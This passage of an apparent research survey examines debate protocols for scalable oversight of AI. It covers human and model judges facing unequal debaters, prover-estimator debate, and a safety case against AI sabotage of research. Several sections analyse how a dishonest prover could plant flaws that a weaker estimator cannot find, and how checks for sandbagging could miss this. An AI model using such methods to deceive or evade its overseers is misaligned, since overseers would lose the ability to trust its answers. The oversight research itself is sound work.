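In the code review, the judge may understand the program far less well than either debater, the author may be better than the reviewer, and the judge may be wrong about how the two compare. Each of these gaps can change without the others. If a developer replaces both debaters with copies of a better model, the judge falls further behind but the debaters stay equal. Most of the experiments concern the gap between the judge and the debaters.

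### Human debaters whose skill the judge did not know

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the team ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single expert who defended the correct answer only half the time.

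When experts argued, judges chose correctly in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges chose correctly in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

The human debaters had the same information but may have differed in skill. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for judges, defenders of correct answers and defenders of wrong answers, but participants learned who had taken part in a debate only after it ended. A judge could therefore know the group's average skill, but not which of the two debaters was better. The main results average over all pairings, so they do not show how accuracy changed when one debater was much stronger than the other.

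In about 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong (46 percent), the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that more skilled debaters would raise judges' accuracy, though they add that dishonest debaters would improve too.

Debaters also quoted slightly less of the story per round than consultants did, even though judges were more accurate in debates. The suggested explanation is that a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation. Because even honest debaters make mistakes, the team did not tell judges to penalise every exposed lie as heavily as possible. According to the paper, a judge's decision then depends on how skilled she thinks the debaters are. Judges in the experiment had to assess this for themselves.

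### Tournaments between unequal models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories with language models as debaters. They made 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, mainly by having a debater draft up to 32 arguments and letting another model pick the most persuasive. Each debater played four others on 291 questions, arguing both sides of every question. Khan and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

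Khan and colleagues used this tournament's matches between unequal debaters only to rate the models. To measure judges' accuracy, they had each model debate a copy of itself on other questions. Judges were more accurate when the model had a higher rating. With the best debaters, model judges reached 76 percent accuracy and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent when they answered without help. These results are evidence about what happens when both debaters improve together.

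The ratings also depend on who is judging. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates in which each of three models, rated 141, 79 and −60 by model judges, argued against a copy of itself. The humans were less accurate with the two lower-rated models than with the top one. Their accuracy was about the same for those two, although the models' ratings were 139 points apart and the top two were only 62 apart. Khan and colleagues infer that people and language models find different things persuasive. Model judges also favoured longer arguments, so debaters with a higher word limit got better ratings until the team imposed strict limits.

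In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They rated five debaters from 512 pairings. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters on tasks where only the debaters could read the source text, but there was hardly any such trend on tasks where judges had the same information as the debaters.

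Kenton and colleagues found that letting a debater choose the best of four drafts seemed to raise its rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They also noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that models rate text from their own family more favorably.

### What a win rate leaves out

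A win rate need not carry any information about how often the judge is right. Let $a_{12}$ be the judge's accuracy when debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2, and $a_{21}$ her accuracy when they swap sides. Debater 1 wins if it is right and the judge is right, or if it is wrong and the judge is wrong. Over both assignments, its win rate is therefore

$$w_1 = \tfrac12\left[a_{12} + (1-a_{21})\right] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a_{12}-a_{21}),$$

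while the judge's overall accuracy is $\tfrac12(a_{12}+a_{21})$. The win rate depends on the difference between the two numbers and accuracy depends on their sum. If $a_{12}$ is 95 percent and $a_{21}$ is 75 percent, debater 1 wins 60 percent of the time and the judge is right in 85 percent of debates. If the numbers are 60 and 40 percent, debater 1 still wins 60 percent of the time, but the judge might as well toss a coin. Debater 1's lead is 70 Elo points in both cases.

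This also explains the result with four drafts. If better drafts help a debater equally whether it is right or wrong, they raise its rating against other debaters but don't help the judge when both sides use them.

Without the swap, a rating also reflects which side a debater was assigned. Suppose two debaters are equally skilled and the side with the correct answer wins 80 percent of the time. A debater assigned the correct answer in three out of four debates will win 65 percent of them and be rated 108 points higher than the other. Khan and colleagues swapped sides for this reason, as did *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which also computed separate ratings for debaters arguing with and against their prior beliefs.

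Both 2024 studies also rated each debater separately for defending correct and wrong answers. All five of Kenton and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, this advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. That result supports the 2018 hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about short stories.

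Even a separate rating for the honest side does not determine the detection probability, because a judge may reject a false answer that nobody has refuted. Suppose the honest debater exposes the flaw with probability $d$, and the judge then always rejects the false answer. If the flaw stays hidden, she still rejects the answer with probability $b$. The honest debater therefore wins with probability $d+(1-d)b$. A win rate of 80 percent is consistent with both $d=0.8$, $b=0$ and $d=0.2$, $b=0.75$.

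In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right 87 percent of the time when the model defended a wrong answer, even without an opponent to expose its lies, because it lied badly. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Because concessions inflate the judge's accuracy, they recommend against using that accuracy to guide improvements to debaters. A debater that beats opponents who give up may be unable to refute a competent liar. Measuring $d$ would require planted flaws.

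### What a rating gap could do to the judge

Khan and colleagues report accuracy only for equal pairs of debaters, but the published ratings allow a rough, illustrative estimate for unequal pairs. An accuracy of 76 percent between copies of one model corresponds to an advantage of 196 points for the honest side. Suppose this advantage is the same for every debater, and the model rated 141 debates the one rated −60, a gap of 201 points, with each equally likely to be the honest side.

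| | What a judge expects if she thinks they are equal | With a gap of 201 points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the stronger debater is honest | 76% | 91% |
| Accuracy when the weaker debater is honest | 76% | 49% |
| Chance that a verdict for the stronger debater is right | 76% | 64% |
| Chance that a verdict for the weaker debater is right | 76% | 84% |

Overall accuracy falls only from 76 to 70 percent, but when the honest debater is weaker, the gap in strength cancels the advantage of honesty. A win by the weaker side is better evidence than a win by the stronger side, as in the economic contests between advocates with different costs.

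In this calculation, knowing which debater is stronger would not change the judge's verdicts, because each verdict would still be more likely right than wrong. But it would change how much she should trust them, which matters if she can ask for an audit or a second debate. A judge who mixed up the stronger and weaker debaters would be 84 percent confident in verdicts that are right only 64 percent of the time.

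The results suggesting that judges' confidence is reliable all come from debates in which the debaters were not deliberately mismatched. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgements made with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 percent of them. The debaters were copies of the same model, and judges' confidence might be much less reliable if one debater were stronger.

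### Judges who fall further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the overseen models become more capable than their overseers. In their debate experiments, they rated the judge and the debating side separately and compared both ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. On three of the four question sets, models with higher Arena scores were better judges, but the debating side's rating stayed roughly flat as its Arena score rose. The researchers expected the flat rating because debate is adversarial, so a stronger model argues better both for the false answer and against it.

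The paper also estimates the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. If the strongest model is 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimated chance that every step succeeds is 51.7 percent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for the three other games in the study. But the estimate for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. It is also an extrapolation, because the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points. Engels and colleagues' scaling laws have no separate parameter for a difference between the debaters, so they cannot show the effect of such a difference.

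In the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, so again only the judge varied. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but did not change significantly in consultancies.

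Results for model judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. The study's title is therefore too sweeping. The human judges started below chance, which left them more room to improve, and even after the debate they were less accurate than GPT-5.2 had been before it.

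The size of the gap between judge and debaters does not explain these results. According to the study, the gap was largest for the human judges and the small open models, yet debate helped the human judges and did not significantly improve any of the open models. How the judge uses the arguments seems to matter at least as much as the size of the gap. Accuracy was also about the same with panels of seven model judges as with panels of three. If neither debater raises the decisive objection, it is missing from the transcript that every judge reads.

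### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to measuring detection probability directly. One debater, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The other, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge is ability. Because software can check the solutions, the team could also score the critic's verdicts, whether or not they convinced the judge.

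The team tested five pairings of a debater model with a judge model. In three, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over a consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. A single critique produced most of the gain, and removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect.

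A larger gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not reliably help. Debate did not help the judge paired with Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but it did help the judge paired with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved only 8.5 points more. Elasky and colleagues found that, for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, treating its objections as testimony.

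The study cannot separate the effects of the two conditions because it has only five pairings, and both conditions fail in the same two. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis about their own experiments. They propose testing before deployment whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A developer would learn more about a debate from these tests than from a win rate, but the tests require problems with known answers that resemble the problems that matter.

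They measure the critic's ability by its macro-F1 score, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. This is still not a detection probability, and a judge needs both of the critic's error rates to interpret its agreement. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A critic that objects to 90 percent of wrong solutions and 30 percent of correct ones has the same macro-F1 as a critic that objects to 70 percent of wrong solutions and 10 percent of correct ones. But when the first critic agrees with a solution, the chance that the solution is wrong is 12.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for the second.

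The study also does not test a critic that is weaker than the proposer, because each pairing has only one debater model.

### An experiment on the judge's belief

None of these experiments varies what the judge believes about the debaters' relative strength. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. paired debaters of unequal strength, but used the results to compute ratings. Michael et al. hid the debaters' identities. The October 2026 study manipulated judges' beliefs about the topic of the debate rather than about the debaters.

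An experiment on this gap could first measure how often each of two debaters exposes flaws planted in a set of arguments. The two would then debate questions with known answers, each defending the correct answer half the time. Some debates between equal debaters would serve as a comparison. Four groups of judges would read the same transcripts. The first would learn which debater is stronger, the second would hear the opposite, the third would hear that they are equal, and the fourth would hear nothing about their strength. Since the transcripts are identical, any difference between the groups must come from what they believe about the debaters.

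The judges should state beforehand how likely they think each debater is to expose a flaw, because they may not believe what the experimenter tells them. They should also report their confidence and have the option of paying for an audit. Measuring accuracy alone could miss the effect, since in the calculation above a mistaken belief leaves the verdict the same but makes the judge trust it too much or too little. Transcripts in which the opponent missed a planted flaw would be the most informative, because the judge then has only the opponent's silence as evidence.

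Such an experiment seems feasible. Distinguishing the 64 and 84 percent in the table with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level would take about 70 verdicts in favor of each debater. Because the weaker debater wins less than a third of the debates, about 250 debates would be needed in all. Detecting the drop in overall accuracy from 76 to 70 percent would take around 860 judgements per condition. For comparison, the October 2026 study had 507 human participants across five conditions.

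People would be better test subjects than language models, at least at first. In the October study, Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, and it answered 13 percent of questions correctly before the debate and 8 percent afterwards. A model told that one debater is stronger might hold on to that belief just as firmly, and the result would then show more about how it follows instructions than about how it weighs evidence.

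A further version could tell the debaters what the judge believes. It would need new debates, because the debaters might then argue differently.

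## Prover-estimator debate: a bounded difference in computing power, 2025–2026

In earlier recursive debates, Alice's false claim fails only if Bob can point to a false step in her argument. He can't do this if her argument is obfuscated, and writing out every step for him to check takes too much computation when the argument is long. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead only has to say how likely each of her subclaims is to be true, and Alice earns her reward by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't do this, and Bob wins.

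Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in a 2025 preprint, whose main theorem contained an error. They corrected it in the version of 23 July 2026 by redefining stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims cannot much change the truth of the main claim.

In the code review, the author now has to supply tests that support the pull request, and the reviewer estimates how likely each part of the author's case is to be correct. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often guess from the code's structure where bugs are likely. If the code fails in a way that neither can identify, the reviewer gives low probabilities, and the author cannot reliably tell which of those probabilities are unreasonable.

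### The protocol, round by round

Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, debate a yes-or-no question through an argument with $d$ levels. Each claim rests on $q$ subclaims, and an agreed rule combines their answers into an answer for the claim. The parameter $\rho$ measures how sensitive this rule is to errors. For example, if a claim needs both of its two subclaims to be true, $\rho = 2$.

To open the debate, Alice answers the question and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability gives "yes" or "no", and Alice receives $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if the draw matches her answer. The rounds then count down from $k=d$ to $k=1$:

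1. Alice says whether Bob's probability $p$ for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw settles it as true or false. His later probabilities may depend on the earlier draws.
4. The rule combines the draws into an outcome, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If Alice said "too low", she receives $(\text{outcome}-p)/\rho^k$, which may be negative. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", nothing.
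5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

At the end, a person judges the last subclaim Alice picked. Alice again bets on the direction of Bob's error, but this time her reward is not scaled down, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose $d=2$ and $\rho=2$, the main claim is true, and Alice is honest throughout. If Bob is honest too, she gets the opening reward of 0.125 and nothing afterwards. If Bob says the claim is only 20 percent likely, her expected opening reward drops to 0.025. But his probability is then 80 percentage points too low, and he has to either admit this or keep lying.

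If he gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, the outcome is 1, and Alice collects $0.8/4 = 0.2$. He can instead stay consistent with his 20 percent by saying that each of the two subclaims has a 40 percent chance of being false and that they are never both false. This halves his error on each subclaim, but payoffs double in the next round. If he tells the truth in that round, Alice collects $0.4/2 = 0.2$. If he keeps lying to the end, he is off by 20 points on the final subclaim, the person says that it is true, and Alice again collects 0.2. In each case, she ends up with 0.225 instead of 0.125, so he loses 0.1 by lying.

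### When neither side can find the flaw

Now suppose that Alice is lying. She breaks a false claim into $q$ subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of $1/q$ of being false instead of having to pick one.

With $q=10$, Bob says that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. The same is true if she says "too high". If she hides the flaw one level deeper, among a hundred subclaims, Bob says 99 percent and is almost always off by only one percentage point.

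An honest Alice who knows that all ten subclaims are true can instead say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. Bob therefore can't make an honest argument lose by treating it as obfuscated, as long as Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims.

The result reverses if Alice knows something Bob doesn't. Suppose she planted the false subclaim and Bob doesn't know which one it is. She picks it, says "too high", and gains 0.9. If the claim needs all ten subclaims to be true and the argument has one level, $\rho=10$ and the reward for honesty is $1/10^2$, or 0.01. Alice earns 90 times as much by making a false argument and then exposing its flaw. Bob was right to reject the main claim, but the rewards would still train Alice to plant flaws.

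### Stability, and what the correction changed

Under the corrected definition, Alice's argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\delta$, an error of at most $\delta$ in each of Bob's subclaim probabilities leads to an error of at most $\rho\delta$ in the probability of the main claim.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and she says two-thirds of them do. The majority fails only if at least a quarter of those supporting papers are wrong. Bob could say there is a 20 percent chance that a random quarter of them are wrong together. His probability for any one paper is then off by only 5 points, but his probability for the main claim is off by 20, so $\rho = 4$. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong paper overturns the majority, and $\rho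 = 50$. For a proof in which all $q$ steps must hold, $\rho = q$.

The first preprint instead measured errors in the conditional probabilities that Bob gives after seeing the earlier draws, and it required $\rho$ to be less than 1 so that errors would shrink from the subclaims up to the main claim. The difference matters when errors occur together. In the majority example, once the draws have made it clear that many papers are wrong, Bob will give the next one about a 25 percent chance of being wrong, although its overall chance is 5 percent. The new definition counts this as an error of 5 points, but under the old one the error was too large for a stability condition limited to, say, 6 points to cover.

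When errors are measured in the new way, $\rho$ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims. The definition therefore allows errors to grow and admits arguments that the old definition excluded, such as a proof in which every step must hold. But the rewards shrink and Bob's workload grows with powers of $\rho$.

An unstable argument mainly hurts honest provers. Alice may be right and still be unable to win with it, but instability gives a dishonest Alice no advantage, because the soundness guarantee does not require arguments to be stable. The first preprint also proposed making arguments stable by supporting every human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. Ten studies that all rely on the same faulty dataset would count as ten pieces of evidence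 unless somebody noticed the shared source.

### The theorem

Besides stability, an honest Alice needs provability, which means that she can correctly answer every question in her argument, from the main claim down to the judgements that people would make at the bottom. Let $V$ be her total reward, $A(x)$ her answer to question $x$, $L(x)$ the correct answer, and $n$ the length of the question in bits. Theorem 6.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts:

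- Completeness: suppose that provability fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, and stability on at most another $\gamma$. Then Alice has an honest strategy that, on all but $2\gamma$ of the questions, earns $\mathbb{E}[V] \ge 1/\rho^{d+1}$ against every estimator, of any size.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's and every $\eta>0$, there is an estimator of size $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ that may query Alice's strategy at each step and holds her average reward to

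$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

An honest Alice therefore earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost every question, while an Alice who is correct on only half the questions earns about half of that against a suitably chosen Bob. A second theorem applies this result to Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits first. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and both sides play to within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of their best, the proof shows that Alice gets at most a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of questions wrong. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the judge cannot use it to determine whether any particular answer is right.

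The proof of soundness only requires Bob to give probabilities whose errors Alice cannot detect, not to know the truth, since an error she can't exploit does not hurt him. The proof constructs such a Bob by starting from uniform probabilities. Whenever a test built from Alice's own strategy can tell his probabilities apart from the correct answers, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. No such test is left after a limited number of adjustments, and the number of adjustments determines Bob's size.

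But each adjustment needs the correct answers, so the procedure, in the paper's words, "cannot be run". It proves that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't show how to build him, so training has to produce him some other way.

### How strong each side has to be

Completeness holds against estimators of any size, so the guarantee survives even if Bob is a billion times more powerful than Alice. If Bob is too weak, however, the soundness guarantee no longer holds, as in the example where Alice knows about a planted flaw and he does not. Alice needs a minimum amount of computing power only when she is honest, and if she falls short of it, true claims may lose.

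The theorem therefore requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by a margin that depends on the structure of the argument. His power is measured in queries to Alice's strategy, so making both debaters ten times faster does not change the requirement. These queries also address the planted flaw, because Bob can use them to find out which subclaim Alice would pick and which way she would bet.

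This came up when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A reader asked what stops Alice from hiding a flaw from Bob. Irving replied that she shouldn't be able to if the two are similar and Bob can see her reasoning or her context, but that this fails if she is a stronger or very different model. He thought such a protocol must somehow ensure that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. This requirement is easy to confuse with the one about computing power. Using similar models with shared access helps ensure that Bob has Alice's information, but it doesn't give him more computing power than she has.

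The amount of extra computing power can be enormous. Take an argument in which each claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, so that $q=2$ and $\rho=2$, with $d=20$ levels and a question of $n=1{,}000$ bits. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the equilibrium result needs $\eta = 0.05/2^{21}$, or about $2.4\times10^{-8}$. Then

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2} = \frac{2\times 64\times 1{,}000\times 400}{(2.4\times10^{-8})^2} \approx 9\times10^{22}.$$

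This figure leaves out the constant that the $O$-notation hides. At a million queries to Alice per second, the work would take almost three billion years. The argument has only $2^{20}$ bottom-level steps, about a million, so checking all of them would take far less computation. Querying Alice this much would guarantee only that she is wrong on fewer than 25 percent of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only when $\rho$ is far below $q$, and in this example the two are equal. Even with a favourable $\rho$, the argument has to be very long before there is a saving. Suppose each claim is a majority vote over nine subclaims that Alice says are all true. Five of them would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho=1.8$. With the same $n$ and $\varepsilon$, and a hidden constant of 1, Bob's bound drops below the number of steps only once the argument has 42 levels and about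 $10^{40}$ steps. Votes over more subclaims lower $\rho$ relative to $q$, but they also make the factor $2^{3q}$ extremely large.

The proof shows that these amounts of computing power are enough for Bob, but he may need less. A trained model might produce good probabilities with very little computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a matching lower bound on his size. For now, the theorem gives no assurance to a developer who runs two equal copies of a model and lets each think for the same amount of time.

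Barnes, whose experiments had identified obfuscated arguments, raised a different objection on the Alignment Forum. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness, but the hard part is telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. If a physicist trusts a long argument from experience but cannot say whether each part holds, she fails the provability condition, so the guarantees of prover-estimator debate do not cover her even if she is right.

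### Reading success off the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. This follows from the soundness inequality if Bob is the estimator that the theorem describes. With $\eta = 0.05/\rho^{d+1}$, an expected payoff of $0.95/\rho^{d+1}$ would then mean that Alice answers at least 90 percent of questions correctly.

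Against a weaker Bob, the same payoff does not show this. Alice earns more than $1/\rho^{d+1}$ when she is honest and Bob makes mistakes, as with the 0.225 in the first example, but also when she plants flaws that he cannot see. A payoff far above $1/\rho^{d+1}$ proves that Bob is weaker than the theorem's estimator, which would have kept the payoff down, but it doesn't show whether Alice is honest. If Alice could have earned $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by honest play and earns much less, she has not learned to play well.

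The reward for honesty can also be too small to detect in practice. In the example with 20 levels, it is about $5\times10^{-7}$, while the payoff from the last round can be almost 1 in either direction. If Alice's payoff varied between debates with a standard deviation of only 0.01, it would take about 440 million debates to bring the standard error of the average down to the size of that reward. Training would have to find the difference between honesty and dishonesty in the same noise. The developer can avoid this by keeping $\rho$ and $d$ small, but that limits the arguments that the protocol can handle.

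### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, for each role. The debates were about questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset based on long reading passages. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, checking the final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

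In each of up to 100 training rounds, the models held three debates on every question in a batch. The estimator learned after every round, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the judge's answer (the Brier score). The prover learned after every fifth round by reinforcement learning, with a reward for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities and for arguments that led to correct answers. It was also penalized for drifting from the original model. The estimator learned more often because it is meant to play a best response to a fixed prover, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend.

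Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In the three- and eight-billion-parameter versions, the estimator's score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a transcript Guan and Hou publish from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims have little to do with the claims they should support, and the estimator gives probabilities close to 50 percent at every level, although it could read the passage.

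Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The experiment is too small to support this. A prover that learns every fifth round gets about 20 updates in 100 rounds, too few to test whether it would reach an equilibrium. Guan and Hou list the size of the models, the shallow debates and the noisy judge among their own limitations. Their abstract says that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover's behaviour barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit them much. The rewards also differed from the protocol's, since the estimator trained on accuracy alone rather than on the opposite of the prover's payoff.

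The experiment provides almost no evidence about the debaters' relative strength. Both sides always came from the same model, and nobody planted flaws to test whether the estimator could cope with an obfuscated argument. The study does show that the protocol has many preconditions that must be met before the debaters' strength becomes relevant. The prover must be able to break a claim into subclaims that bear on it, and models of this size could not reliably do that. Guan and Hou's plan for later work starts with these preconditions. It would first make the judge's answers reliable, then select coherent arguments, and then train the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate, before letting the two sides compete.

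### A second debater who only has to sample

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems that requires much less of Bob. Alice again breaks a claim into subclaims, but now she also states an answer to each. Bob first works out how sensitive her argument is to wrong answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the permitted $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a person judges the final one.

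To get these probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the $\rho$ in the corrected definition of stability. If the main claim is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$. When Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support her, he picks one of those papers at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one.

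Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, whatever Alice does. Suppose each claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims and the argument has three levels, giving 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob then catches a lie with probability at least $1/64$ per debate, so 191 debates are enough to catch one 95 percent of the time. An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims wins every debate.

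This is a large improvement for a judge who does not know how good the debaters are. In the debates discussed so far, the detection probability depended on Bob's skill, which the judge had to guess or measure. Here she can calculate a lower bound on that probability from Alice's argument and the number of levels. Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false, and his calculation uses only public information, so an ordinary program could do his job, at least when there are few subclaims or the rule is as simple as a vote. A stronger Bob can still help by going straight to a flaw he sees, but the guarantee does not rely on this, and a judge who is unsure of Bob can have the program make the choices.

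The guarantee is also stronger because it holds for each question separately rather than on average, and because each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to be retrained if she changes hers.

The debate has to be repeated many times to catch a lie reliably. When each claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true and there are 20 levels, catching a lie with 95 percent probability takes about 3.1 million debates, three times the number of steps in the whole argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only ask questions. To be right 95 percent of the time in this example, Bob and the judge together must ask at least 0.9 times $2^{20}$, or about 940,000, questions, including those on which Bob predicts the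 human answer himself. Doubly efficient debate can reduce the number of questions that real people have to answer to one, but the remaining work still has to be done by someone.

The lower bound shows that a better Bob would need to know something about the answers beyond what he can learn by asking for them one at a time. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or Alice's computational limits, though they don't know how. Such a protocol would presumably bring back assumptions about how the two compare.

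Repetition also makes the judge's own mistakes matter more. If Alice has to win all 191 debates and the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims at the bottom, an honest Alice has about an 85 percent chance of losing at least once. The theorem avoids this by assuming human judgement is always right.

### What a safety case assumes about the debaters

Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2025 safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. They ask how a developer could show that a slightly superhuman system doing AI research inside the company will not sabotage the work. The developer would have to argue that training reaches an equilibrium in which the system is mostly honest, that further training during use keeps errors rare, and that a few errors cannot do unacceptable damage. The last step matters because a guarantee about averages allows some dishonest answers. Buhl and colleagues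 do not think that anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind.

The sketch requires both debaters to play close to their best, without holding back during training, but they don't have to be equal. It also assumes that the protocol rules out obfuscated arguments and that the human judgements at the bottom of the debate are mostly right. If an argument is not stable, the developer gets no answer, but should not get a false one.

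To check that Alice has not held back, Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other things, keeping her fixed and training Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, this counts as evidence that she was not avoiding good strategies. This is a sensible test of whether Bob had stopped improving too early, but it can't distinguish between Bob having found the best possible reply and Bob having reached his limit. If Alice plants flaws that no model of Bob's size can find, more training won't help him, her reward will stay where it is, and the test will give the same result as it would for an honest Alice.

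The developer can learn a little by comparing Alice's reward with $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If her reward stays well above that level however long Bob trains, he is too weak for the soundness theorem to apply, and the developer at least knows that the safety case has a gap. The developer could then close the gap by giving Bob more computing power, or access to Alice's reasoning, until her reward comes down. If it never does, the developer has to find out by other means what Alice can do that Bob cannot.

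## Guarantees for a designer who does not know what the agents can do, 2026

A developer who cannot find out how two debaters compare could use only one, or look for rules that work however the two compare. In 2026, Chen and colleagues removed the second debater, while Bergemann and colleagues kept several agents but assumed that the designer knows neither what they want nor what they can do.

### Sampling the answers of a single prover

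The verifier in Chen and colleagues' model has a short description of a long computation that uses people's answers to $\ell$ questions as it runs. The prover claims that the output is "yes", and the verifier wants to check this by putting only a few of the questions to people.

No single-prover protocol can do this for every computation. Suppose the output is "yes" only if all of a million answers are "yes". The prover can falsify one answer, and a verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. In a debate, the opponent could point to the false answer. Chen and colleagues credit the general impossibility theorem to a 2025 paper by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

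They therefore consider computations that are "$\varepsilon$-robust", meaning that the output stays the same if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. Their cheapest protocol for these has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry was on the list, but it cannot change one.
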